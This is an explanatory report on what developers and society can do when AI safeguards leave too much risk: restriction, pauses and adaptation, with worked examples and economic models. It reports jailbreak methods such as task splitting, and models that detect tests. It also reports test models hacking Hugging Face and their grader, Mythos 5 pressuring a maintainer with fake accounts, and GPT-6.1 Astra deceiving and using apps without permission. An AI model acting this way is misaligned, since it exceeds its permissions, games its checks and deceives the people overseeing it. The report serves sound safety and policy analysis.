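# Restricting deployment, pausing frontier development and adapting society to AI risks that safeguards cannot remove

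## What to do when safeguards are not enough

Companies that build artificial intelligence manage its dangers mainly through technical mitigations, which are changes to a model or its safeguards that lower risk at the source. For example, they train a model to refuse harmful requests, add filters and secure the files that contain the model. The risk that remains after a developer has applied every available mitigation is called residual risk. For some capabilities, it may still be higher than a company, a government or the public will accept.

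When safeguards are not enough, three responses remain. Restricted deployment means making the model available only to some users, for some uses or in some places, or to nobody. Limits on development either slow the growth of capabilities (pacing) or halt a defined kind of work for a set time or until stated conditions hold (a moratorium, or pause). Societal adaptation leaves the AI system as it is and changes society so that a given capability does less harm. Companies already face this choice. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training efforts in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for containing it.

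The stakes are highest with frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. As of December 2026, these models work through long tasks without supervision, and some of their capabilities are dangerous. In May 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that the length of the cybersecurity tasks frontier models could finish alone, in a narrow set of tests, had been doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up. In biology, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had already found in December 2025 that models outperformed human experts by up to 90% at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. In July 2026 a model being tested at OpenAI hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, on its own, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*. A few weeks later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development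 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the top cybersecurity threshold in the company's risk framework.

### How technical mitigations work

Some mitigations change what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they rated well. Developers also collect attacks that get round the model's refusals and train it to resist them.

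Other mitigations add filters around the model instead of changing it. The filters check each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user, and block any that look dangerous. Both kinds of mitigation depend on securing the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines without the developer's filters.

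Each of these measures sometimes fails, so developers use several together. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out sandboxes for models still in research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment (the company's own use of a model, whether or not outsiders have access), and further protections against misuse once the model is on the market.

### Why some risks escape them

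A jailbreak is a technique that gets past a model's safeguards. One such technique splits a forbidden task into parts that look harmless on their own. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, someone who wants to hot-wire a car asks how to reach the ignition switch in one conversation and which wires have to touch in another. Training a model against known attacks helps, but developers need examples of an attack first, and attackers keep inventing new methods. One public exercise collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

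Defences have improved a good deal. For certain kinds of malicious request, AISI measured a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. But it also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Safeguards also vary between companies, and an attacker can choose the weakest model. When the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models, the cost of finding a reliable jailbreak differed more than a hundredfold (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). FAR.AI adds that known defences would close every gap it found, but this makes little difference to the public until the developers that lack those defences apply them.

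Publishing a model's weights removes many of these defences at once. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so users can switch off the filters or undo the refusal training, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by less than a year. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive tampering, so far without much success. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), "unlearning" methods, which are meant to delete hazardous knowledge, have tended to obscure it instead, and retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken state-of-the-art protections. Bengio and colleagues consider it more promising to keep dangerous material out of the training data, although filtering so much text is expensive and error-prone.

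A developer that means to keep its weights private can still lose them. Meta's Llama model leaked online in 2023, one week after Meta offered it to researchers on request. Lin (2026) reported in *警惕AI資安風險*, an article for the Taiwanese site Yam News, that intruders at the American start-up Fireworks AI accessed customers' datasets and incomplete model weights in October 2026. Capabilities can also spread without theft of weights through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Nothing obliges that developer to reproduce the stronger model's safeguards. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of distilling the leading American models.

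Some developers choose not to use safeguards. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites the French company Mistral, which released some of its model weights without safeguards so that users could test and refine their own moderation. Bernardi and colleagues expect the number of developers to grow as costs fall, and their decisions about safeguards to vary more as a result. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train. Two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024 some 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A country can make safeguards compulsory, but others may not follow. Even at the leading companies, safeguards may cover only the public product. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) cites the researchers Alan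 Chan and Sam Manning, who warn that companies have often left out internal safeguards.

Nobody yet has a dependable method for ensuring that AI models are aligned. AISI (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given. AISI was investigating a failure of its own tests in July 2026, when Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project outside the test and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, a real person, into accepting it. The attempt did no real-world harm. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that he considers most current models fairly well aligned but is very worried about future ones.

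Part of the difficulty is that training rewards answers that people rate well, and people are poor judges of work they cannot check. This problem is likely to grow as models take on harder work. Mathematical proofs of safety would give firmer assurance, but Bengio and colleagues report that researchers cannot yet scale them to large models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI concedes that it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds new complexity.

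Finally, some harms occur without anyone intending them and without any single bad output, so a filter that examines requests one at a time can't catch them. Bernardi and colleagues describe institutions that hand decisions to AI because, in each case, it seems more efficient than a person. As the systems' work gets harder for people to supervise, the institutions come to rely on AI auditors as well, and important decisions end up outside effective human oversight.

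### From a new capability to its harm

If a developer cannot make a model safe enough, it helps to ask what else has to happen before anyone gets hurt. Bernardi and colleagues divide this path into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Their running example is spear phishing, which means sending fraudulent messages tailored to a particular person or firm.

A company builds a general-purpose model that can write convincing phishing messages (development), and the model becomes available to many users, including a cybercriminal (diffusion). The criminal uses it to send these messages in bulk to the staff of an arms manufacturer (use). One employee falls for a message, and the criminal gets into the firm's confidential files (initial harm). He sells them to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to exploit its weaknesses, and more people die as a result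 (impact).

Each response acts at a different point in this chain. Limits on development act before the first step. The company does not build the more capable model, or builds it later. Restricted deployment acts between development and diffusion. The company might offer the model only to customers it has vetted, so the criminal has to get access another way. Adaptation acts on the last three steps, when the criminal already has the model.

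Technical mitigations can also act early in the chain, for instance when the company trains the model to refuse to write phishing messages, and this has caused some confusion over terms. Bernardi and colleagues use the term "capability-modifying interventions" for everything that affects which capabilities exist and who gets them. This includes filtering the model's answers, withholding the model from the public and not training it at all. Someone who finds that safeguards are not enough needs to distinguish these three. Filtering is a technical mitigation, withholding the model is restricted deployment, and not training it is a limit on development.

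The distinction between mitigation and adaptation comes from climate policy, where mitigation means cutting emissions and adaptation means measures such as building flood defences and planting different crops. Bernardi and colleagues quote an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance. They also argue that adaptation to AI can target harmful uses of a model at a later stage, without restricting beneficial ones. Removing a model's knowledge of virology, by contrast, might frustrate a bioterrorist but would also hinder students and scientists trying to combat disease.

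Such measures take three forms. The first, avoidance, makes the harmful use rarer by making it harder or less worthwhile. The arms manufacturer can keep its staff's names and contact details private, and the state can threaten phishers with prison. Punishment comes after the crime, but Bernardi and colleagues count it as avoidance because the threat of it deters people.

Defence means making the phishing campaign less likely to succeed, assuming it takes place. The manufacturer trains its staff to recognise suspicious messages and installs software that flags them. It also restricts the most sensitive files to very few people, who need a colleague's approval to open them, so that an intruder gains less from one careless click.

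Remedy means limiting the harm after the criminal has stolen the manufacturer's documents and sold them to a foreign state. If the manufacturer has planted false documents among the real ones, the foreign state cannot be sure what it has bought. Documents are often of little use without the know-how of the people who wrote them, so a government can also reduce the incentives for those people to work for the foreign state.

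*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion essay by Bernardi, gives a more everyday example, in which criminals automate financial scams against the public. Better spam filters and public awareness serve as defence, and insurance or compensation as remedy. Bernardi defines resilience as a society's capacity to keep spotting risks, choosing responses and carrying them out.

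Bernardi and colleagues offer their lists as an aid to brainstorming and do not endorse any particular measure. The two phishing cases differ in how much a remedy can repair. An insurer can repay everything a fraud victim lost, leaving little lasting financial damage, but nobody can compensate the people who die because a foreign state has copied a weapon. When the impact cannot be remedied, protection depends mostly on avoidance and defence, or on keeping the capability from spreading.

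## Deciding that a risk cannot be mitigated directly

Before a developer withholds a model or slows its research, it has to establish that its safeguards leave too much risk. To do this, it describes the threat, measures what the model can do, tests the safeguards, estimates the remaining risk and compares that estimate with a limit fixed beforehand. OpenAI took most of these steps publicly in August and September 2026 with Astra, a model it suspected had reached its top cybersecurity threshold.

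### From the threat to the limit

A useful description of a threat covers who would do the harm, how the model would help them, and what they could achieve without it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines a threshold this way for new chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. The baseline is what the same team could do with the best models of 2023.

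OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classes a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. OpenAI then had to guard against both criminals using Astra and Astra launching attacks on its own.

OpenAI took several weeks to measure the capability. On 7 August it said only that it "cannot rule out" critical capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra got a perfect score on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but those flaws might have been in its training data. So OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did well on it and also used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tested it against a hardened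 browser and operating system, and it broke through both. On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

Testing safeguards mostly means attacking them. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% would still have had to get past the filters around the model, so the refusal rate alone does not measure the residual risk. Anthropic has long paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 the company met its goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks of its biological weapons filters at least as well as all those outsiders combined.

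For the last two steps, OpenAI published no figure, only the conclusion that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy commits the company to analysing the risk left after mitigation and explaining whether the benefits justify it, but sets no numerical limit on expected harm. A calculation with invented numbers shows what such a limit would involve.

### A worked example

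Suppose people try to use a model for harm 10,000 times a year, and its filters stop 99.5% of those attempts, so 50 get through. If 1 in 500 of those leads to serious harm, the expected number of serious events is 50 ÷ 500 = 0.1 a year, or one every ten years on average. If the developer had set a limit of 0.01 a year, only five attempts could get through, so the filters would have to stop 99.95%.

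| Share of attempts stopped | Attempts that get through | Expected serious events a year |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 50 | 0.1 |
| 99.95% | 5 | 0.01 |
| None (downloadable weights, no filter) | 10,000 | 20 |

Raising the filters' success rate from 99.5% to 99.95% means cutting failures by nine tenths, and it is hard to verify. Even if the filters stopped every attack in a test, the developer would need about 6,000 independent attacks to be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below 0.05%. Real attackers also repeat whatever works rather than picking their methods at random.

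The result depends heavily on what the developer counts. If the 10,000 are people, and each makes ten independent attempts against the 99.5% filter, about 490 of them get through at least once. The expected number of serious events rises to roughly one a year, ten times the first estimate. The 1-in-500 figure is even less reliable, because serious events are too rare to measure it directly. A developer could reasonably end up with a range that spans the limit, and it needs to decide in advance whether to proceed in that case.

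### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise about what a developer will do if a model reaches a certain capability or level of risk. Developers make it early so that they decide before they have a finished model they want to sell. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep the risk below them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing such risks in 2025.

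OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches a High capability threshold until the associated risks "are sufficiently minimized". At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risks during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

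The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* allows general release of a model with critical capabilities only if a company governance body finds the safety case adequate. If available mitigations might not be enough, the response may include putting deployment or further development on hold, but this wording leaves the company considerable discretion over whether to do so.

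The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is stricter on this point. Developers that sign it agree to define beforehand what level of systemic risk (large-scale risk from the most capable models) they will accept, and to continue developing, selling or using a model only if its risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must act before proceeding, for example by adding mitigations, restricting the model or withdrawing it. Signing is optional, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. In May OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices correspond to the code and to Californian law.

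The companies' frameworks also let them take rivals' actions into account. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's 2025 text also warns that whether it adopts some measures may depend on whether others do. The reasoning is that one company's restraint does little to protect the public if a less careful competitor offers the same capability. But the exception applies exactly when keeping the commitment would hurt a company most.

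### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, contained the best-known pledge to stop training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes that policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its ability to follow the safety procedures. This requirement applied regardless of what other companies did.

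Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed it. The current version, 3.4, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

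Anthropic still makes a conditional promise to delay "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that could automate AI research. If it has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. If some rivals are close behind and careless, it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. If it justifies going ahead mainly by citing the risk from others' models, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must both approve the risk report.

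Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. An Anthropic employee replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. Both points can be true. A promise that a company can rewrite still puts some pressure on it, but outsiders cannot base their plans on that promise. A company can also pause without having promised to. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

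### Two failures at OpenAI

The July 2026 hack of Hugging Face happened during a cybersecurity test inside OpenAI, when the agents being tested attacked outside systems unrelated to their task. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei (2026) writes that they also tried to break into the program that graded them. He concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but worries that more capable agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He also reports milder incidents at other companies, including Anthropic.

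OpenAI later tested the safeguards on its public products and concluded that they would have prevented the attack. The weakness was in its research environment, where OpenAI had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run or test in which a model could use tools. A developer that measures only the safeguards on its public product can badly misjudge the residual risk, because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it.

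OpenAI's training pause after the incident lasted two weeks, though it held back its largest planned run until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reproduces a letter from US senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted much more than this, reminding OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta of their pledges. OpenAI had promised in 2025 to "halt further development" at the critical level until strong safeguards were in place, and Sanders argued that it was time to do so. OpenAI could answer that it had put the safeguards in place. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra in September, with tighter limits on its most advanced cyber capabilities.

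On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. According to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, the model had shown high levels of deception and gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that it also ignored instructions in internal tests and used apps without permission. These faults are more serious because the model's main selling point was going to be its ability to handle tasks with less human help.

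OpenAI ran the tests, set the threshold and made the decision itself, without an order from a regulator. The decision applied to only one model, and OpenAI continued work on the series, releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Still, the company gave up a finished product weeks before its launch because of test results, which is good evidence that such tests can change what a developer does.

### How the decision goes wrong

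Failing to show that a model is dangerous is weak evidence that it is safe. The testers may have lacked time or skill, or may not have given the model the tools that a determined attacker would. For this reason, Anthropic began in 2024 to require a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of relying on tests specified in advance. When it is unclear whether a model is dangerous, developers have tended to add protections and release it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did so in 2025, after tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons.

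Bengio and colleagues find that it has also become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test, so dangerous capabilities may go unnoticed. This makes one of Astra's most encouraging results harder to interpret. OpenAI put models in a simulated version of the test that led to the Hugging Face attack and left them opportunities to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. Astra may be better behaved, or it may have been better at recognising the test, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

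A third problem is that developers judge themselves. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the final decision on a risk report. The company must obtain an outside review only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Companies that assess themselves can reach opposite conclusions about similar dangers. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work days after Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was arguing that the whole industry should slow down, and had offered to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

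Finally, a company can move a threshold as its models approach it. Anthropic's list of changes to its policy has several examples. In October 2024 the company turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a "checkpoint". Reaching it leads to more testing but no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically. In May 2025 the company stopped requiring its ASL-3 security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, eight days before it first applied that standard to a model.

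Anthropic has also revised its threshold for automated AI research twice in 2026. A model now meets it if it could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. Since July, the second test has excluded cases where AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays steady. Anthropic argues that such a trend might well continue without accelerating, and admits that the threshold has been hard to define. These may all be honest corrections to early guesses, but outsiders have trouble telling because the company that would face the consequences of crossing a threshold also defines it. Applying changes only to future models would help, as would requiring approval from someone with no stake in the launch.

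### Can anyone make a strong safety case?

A strong safety case would avoid much of this by putting the burden of proof on the developer. Some AI safety researchers doubt that companies will manage to produce one for the systems that matter most, those that outperform human experts at nearly all intellectual work. The developer would have to protect the model's weights from the world's best-resourced intelligence agencies, and doing so could take years and badly slow its research. It would also have to rule out scheming, in which a model hides its own aims while appearing to cooperate.

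The second requirement is hard to meet even on favourable assumptions. Suppose the evidence lowers the probability of scheming to 3%, scheming would lead to catastrophe unless stopped, and the limit for the probability of catastrophe is 0.25%. Monitoring and other controls must then cut the risk by a factor of twelve, and the developer must show that they do so against a model that may be trying to defeat them. The sceptics expect that a company unable to show this would carry on, because pausing for several years would leave it unable to compete. Some sceptics would not even want a relatively careful company to stop alone. The sceptics conclude that researchers should favour work that could produce clear evidence of danger over tests whose bad results nobody would act on.

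OpenAI accepts part of the criticism and treats the full safety case as an "aspirational north star". In the meantime it wants simpler documentation, and its guidelines for this also cover how to investigate incidents. Anthropic recommends requiring more evidence as the danger grows. Where sabotage by a model is merely plausible, a fairly simple argument based on the model's limited abilities may be enough, while stronger models require evidence from monitoring and about their behaviour. These simpler documents can still expose a missing safeguard, and might have exposed the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring.

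The reply is weaker for the most capable systems, where the sceptics' argument is strongest. A developer that cannot make the case for such a system has no grounds for treating the residual risk as acceptable, even though it has not proved that the model is dangerous. Under a limit that requires proof of safety, this failure is reason enough to stop relying on safeguards alone.

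## Choosing between restriction, delay and adaptation

If a developer cannot show its system is safe but a fix is close, it should usually keep working on the safeguards. Restriction, delay and adaptation matter when a fix is years away or nobody knows how to make one. Restriction works best when customers cause the harm, few other developers can offer the same capability, and a small group of trusted users would get most of the benefit. Delay is better when the model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it, or when the damage would be permanent and defenders need time to prepare. But it achieves little unless rivals wait too or are far behind. The case for adaptation is strongest when the capability will spread whatever one company does, and society can build defences in time.

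### What the choice depends on

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI put new protections in place within weeks, but nobody can say how long it will take to find a reliable way to align systems more capable than the people overseeing them. A slow fix may also come too late if someone else publishes an equivalent model without safeguards first.

Where the harm begins also matters. Vetting customers would not have prevented that attack, because it began inside OpenAI. Without better containment, OpenAI could have prevented it only by not training or running those models.

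A pause has a different weakness because it leaves existing models in place. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical model of two competing AI firms, assumes that the risk of disaster depends on how far the most capable system exceeds what current safety methods can handle. On that assumption, a pause keeps the gap from widening, but the risk continues until safety work closes the gap. A company whose dangerous model is already on the market would therefore have to restrict that model as well as pause work on the next one.

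The number of other developers determines how long a restriction or delay is useful. As training costs fall, a limit set at a fixed level of capability covers more small developers. Bernardi and colleagues expect that it could one day reach individual citizens, which they consider impractical and undesirable. A limit on only the most capable models of the day is easier to enforce, but dangerous capabilities then spread freely once more capable models exist, so society has to adapt to them anyway.

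In some fields defenders can use a new capability before attackers do. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, point out that in cybersecurity a developer can give defenders early access to a model so they can find and patch flaws before criminals get the same tool. A short restriction then gives defenders time to adapt. Fist and Khan are much less optimistic about biology. AI models can already design working viral genomes, and they doubt that protective equipment or other defences would be ready in time to stop an attack. This makes it more important to limit who has the capability.

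Finally, each response gives up different benefits. Restricting a model to vetted customers gives up little if they are the people who need it most. Keeping the weights private gives up more. Bernardi and colleagues list faster innovation, outside scrutiny and more widely shared decision-making power among the advantages of open models. A delay withholds the new model from everyone. Fist and Khan argue that a temporary limit on automated AI research need not slow innovation overall, because companies could move staff and computing power to applying existing models in other fields. That depends on whether companies do so, and Fist and Khan accept that a badly designed limit could do more harm than good.

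### Learning about the harm before adopting

Economists have modeled this choice for cases where nobody knows how harmful a technology will be. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, in which case each sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how powerful the technology has become, and some sectors cannot switch back. Society learns about the danger only by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes one look less likely.

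If the technology suits all sectors equally well, society should switch a sector when:

N − O > pλη × [O/(r − h) + (d − 1)N/(r − g)]

Here N is the sector's output with the new technology and grows at rate g, while O is its output with the old technology and grows at rate h. Society discounts the future at rate r. The current probability that a disaster lies ahead is p. If one does, λ is its yearly rate of arrival and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The damage, d, is a multiple of the new technology's output. The left side is the immediate gain from switching, and the right side is the expected loss from getting stuck. That loss consists of the old output the sector gives up and the damage in excess of the new technology's output.

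In their main example, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% probability that a disaster is coming, in which case it arrives after 20 years on average. Half the sectors that have switched cannot go back, and damage ranges from one to five times output. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years, with most of the switching late in that period. Under the rule above, only about 3% of sectors should have switched by year 20, when the probability of disaster has fallen to 8%, and about 29% by year 30.

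Surprisingly, if the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. Faster growth makes a future disaster more damaging and a short delay less important compared with the large gains to come.

This result depends on damage exceeding what the technology produces. If damage is small, society should adopt faster when growth is faster, but still gradually. If every sector can switch back (η = 0), the right side of the rule is zero and society should switch as soon as the new technology produces more than the old one. Acemoglu and Lensman add that faster adoption can also be optimal if regulation prevents misuse. By the same logic, society can adopt sooner if adaptation reduces the damage or makes switching back easier.

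Acemoglu and Lensman's model is more about using a technology than inventing it, so it supports restriction more directly than a pause on training. In the model, companies that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too early. A government could correct this with taxes, or keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has proved relatively safe. The government would need to know roughly which sectors those are. Acemoglu and Lensman also stress that the values in their example are very uncertain.

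In the main model of *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) instead assumes that harms come to light only when people use AI, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit b in each of two periods and, if AI turns out to be harmful, also damage d, which is larger than b. A regulator who thinks AI is harmful with probability p and expects to learn nothing should adopt it only if b is greater than pd.

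But full adoption in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful. If it is, the regulator withdraws it. Otherwise society enjoys b again in the second period, to which the regulator gives a weight β. The expected total is b − pd + β(1 − p)b, which is positive when:

p < (1 + β)b / (d + βb)

Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the plus sign follows from his expected total. In an invented example, b is 1, d is 4 and β is 0.9. Without learning, the regulator should adopt AI only if the probability of harm is below 25%. With learning, the limit rises to 39%, because what the regulator learns from the trial can justify an expected loss in the first period.

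If the regulator cannot withdraw the technology, however, the same numbers make full adoption best only when the probability of harm is below 15%. At somewhat higher probabilities, the regulator should adopt AI partially and wait for evidence before going further. If researchers can discover the harm in a laboratory, the regulator does not need to adopt AI early to learn about it. In that case, even an optimistic regulator has a reason to wait when adoption is irreversible.

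The choice therefore depends on whether a harm shows up in tests. Gans thinks laboratory methods work well where conditions resemble real use, as with medicines, and less well where the harm depends on how people change their behaviour. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial and still have wider effects later. His model supports early, reversible use for harms like these. It does not cover a catastrophe that leaves no second period to correct the mistake. Gans is mainly concerned with more familiar harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks.

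Gans also finds that preparing for harm can weaken or strengthen the case for adopting AI early. If people learn by using AI and can withdraw it, good defences reduce the need to adopt it early, since there is less to lose from remaining ignorant. If they learn in the laboratory and cannot withdraw it, good defences make earlier adoption more attractive.

Regulators may not know which kind of learning will matter more. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds and finds that a cap on the growth rate, adjusted as evidence comes in, gives the best worst-case guarantee.

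### Growth against the risk of extinction

In these models society survives the disaster and counts the cost. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long society should use an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate g and carries a probability δ of extinction. Society should stop when:

v(c) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones estimates it at about 6 for the United States today, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra income matters less to them.

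If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the right side is 10, so society should keep using the AI until the value of life has risen from 6 to 10. The time this takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, society should use the AI for 40 years. People would end up 55 times richer, with a one-in-three chance of extinction over that period. If the benefit shrinks faster (a risk aversion of 2 instead of 1, in economists' terms), society should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk of extinction has reached 4%.

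At a yearly risk of 2%, the right side is only 5, so society should not use the AI at all. Jones made up both risk figures as illustrations, and experts' estimates differ by far more than one percentage point. Because the rule switches from 40 years of use to none between 1% and 2%, it cannot settle whether to pause, but it shows how valuable better risk estimates would be.

Medical progress can reverse the cautious results. In a second version of the model, society faces a single gamble when it adopts AI. With a risk aversion of 2, it should accept at most a 4.9% chance of extinction in exchange for 10% growth. If AI also halves the death rate, that limit rises to 29%, because longer lives keep their value even for people so rich that more consumption hardly helps them.

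Jones mostly compares using AI with not using it, and leaves out investment in safety. He notes that waiting may be best while the risk can still be reduced, which is the main argument for delay. His later chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is worthwhile in most scenarios, even if future generations count for nothing. This supports a large budget, but society would still have to decide how to divide it between better safeguards and other measures.

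### A worked example over 24 months

A simpler calculation can compare the responses directly. Suppose a model causes 12 units of harm a month, and an open-weight equivalent will appear after eight months. Until then, restricting access cuts the harm by 90% but costs 5 units a month in lost benefits. Adaptation costs 40 units and cuts harm by 70% once the defences are ready, at the end of month 8. All these numbers are invented. The totals over two years are:

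- **No response:** 24 × 12 = 288
- **Restriction alone:** 8 × (1.2 + 5) + 16 × 12 = 241.6
- **Adaptation alone:** 40 + 8 × 12 + 16 × 3.6 = 193.6
- **Both:** 8 × (1.2 + 5) + 40 + 16 × 3.6 = 147.2

Adaptation does better than restriction here mainly because it works for 16 months instead of eight. Restriction alone would have to last more than 16 months to do as well. The two work best together, since restriction reduces harm until the defences are ready. Once they are, restriction would prevent only another 3.24 units of harm a month and still cost 5, so the company should lift it even if no open equivalent has appeared.

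For delay, we assume that the company builds the model eight months later and no rival builds it sooner. There is no harm during those months, but the lost benefits are higher, say 8 units a month, because nobody can use the model.

The kind of harm also varies between the columns of the table below. In the first column, society repairs each month's damage before the next month. In the second, nobody can repair the damage, so each month's damage does the same harm again every month until the two years end. In the third, all the harm comes from the company's own use of the model, but people outside the company suffer it, so their defences still help.

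| Response | Repairable harm from customers | Permanent harm from customers | Repairable harm from internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 288 | 3,600 | 288 |
| Restriction alone | 241.6 | 1,868.8 | 328 |
| Adaptation alone | 193.6 | 2,497.6 | 193.6 |
| Restriction and adaptation | 147.2 | 766.4 | 233.6 |
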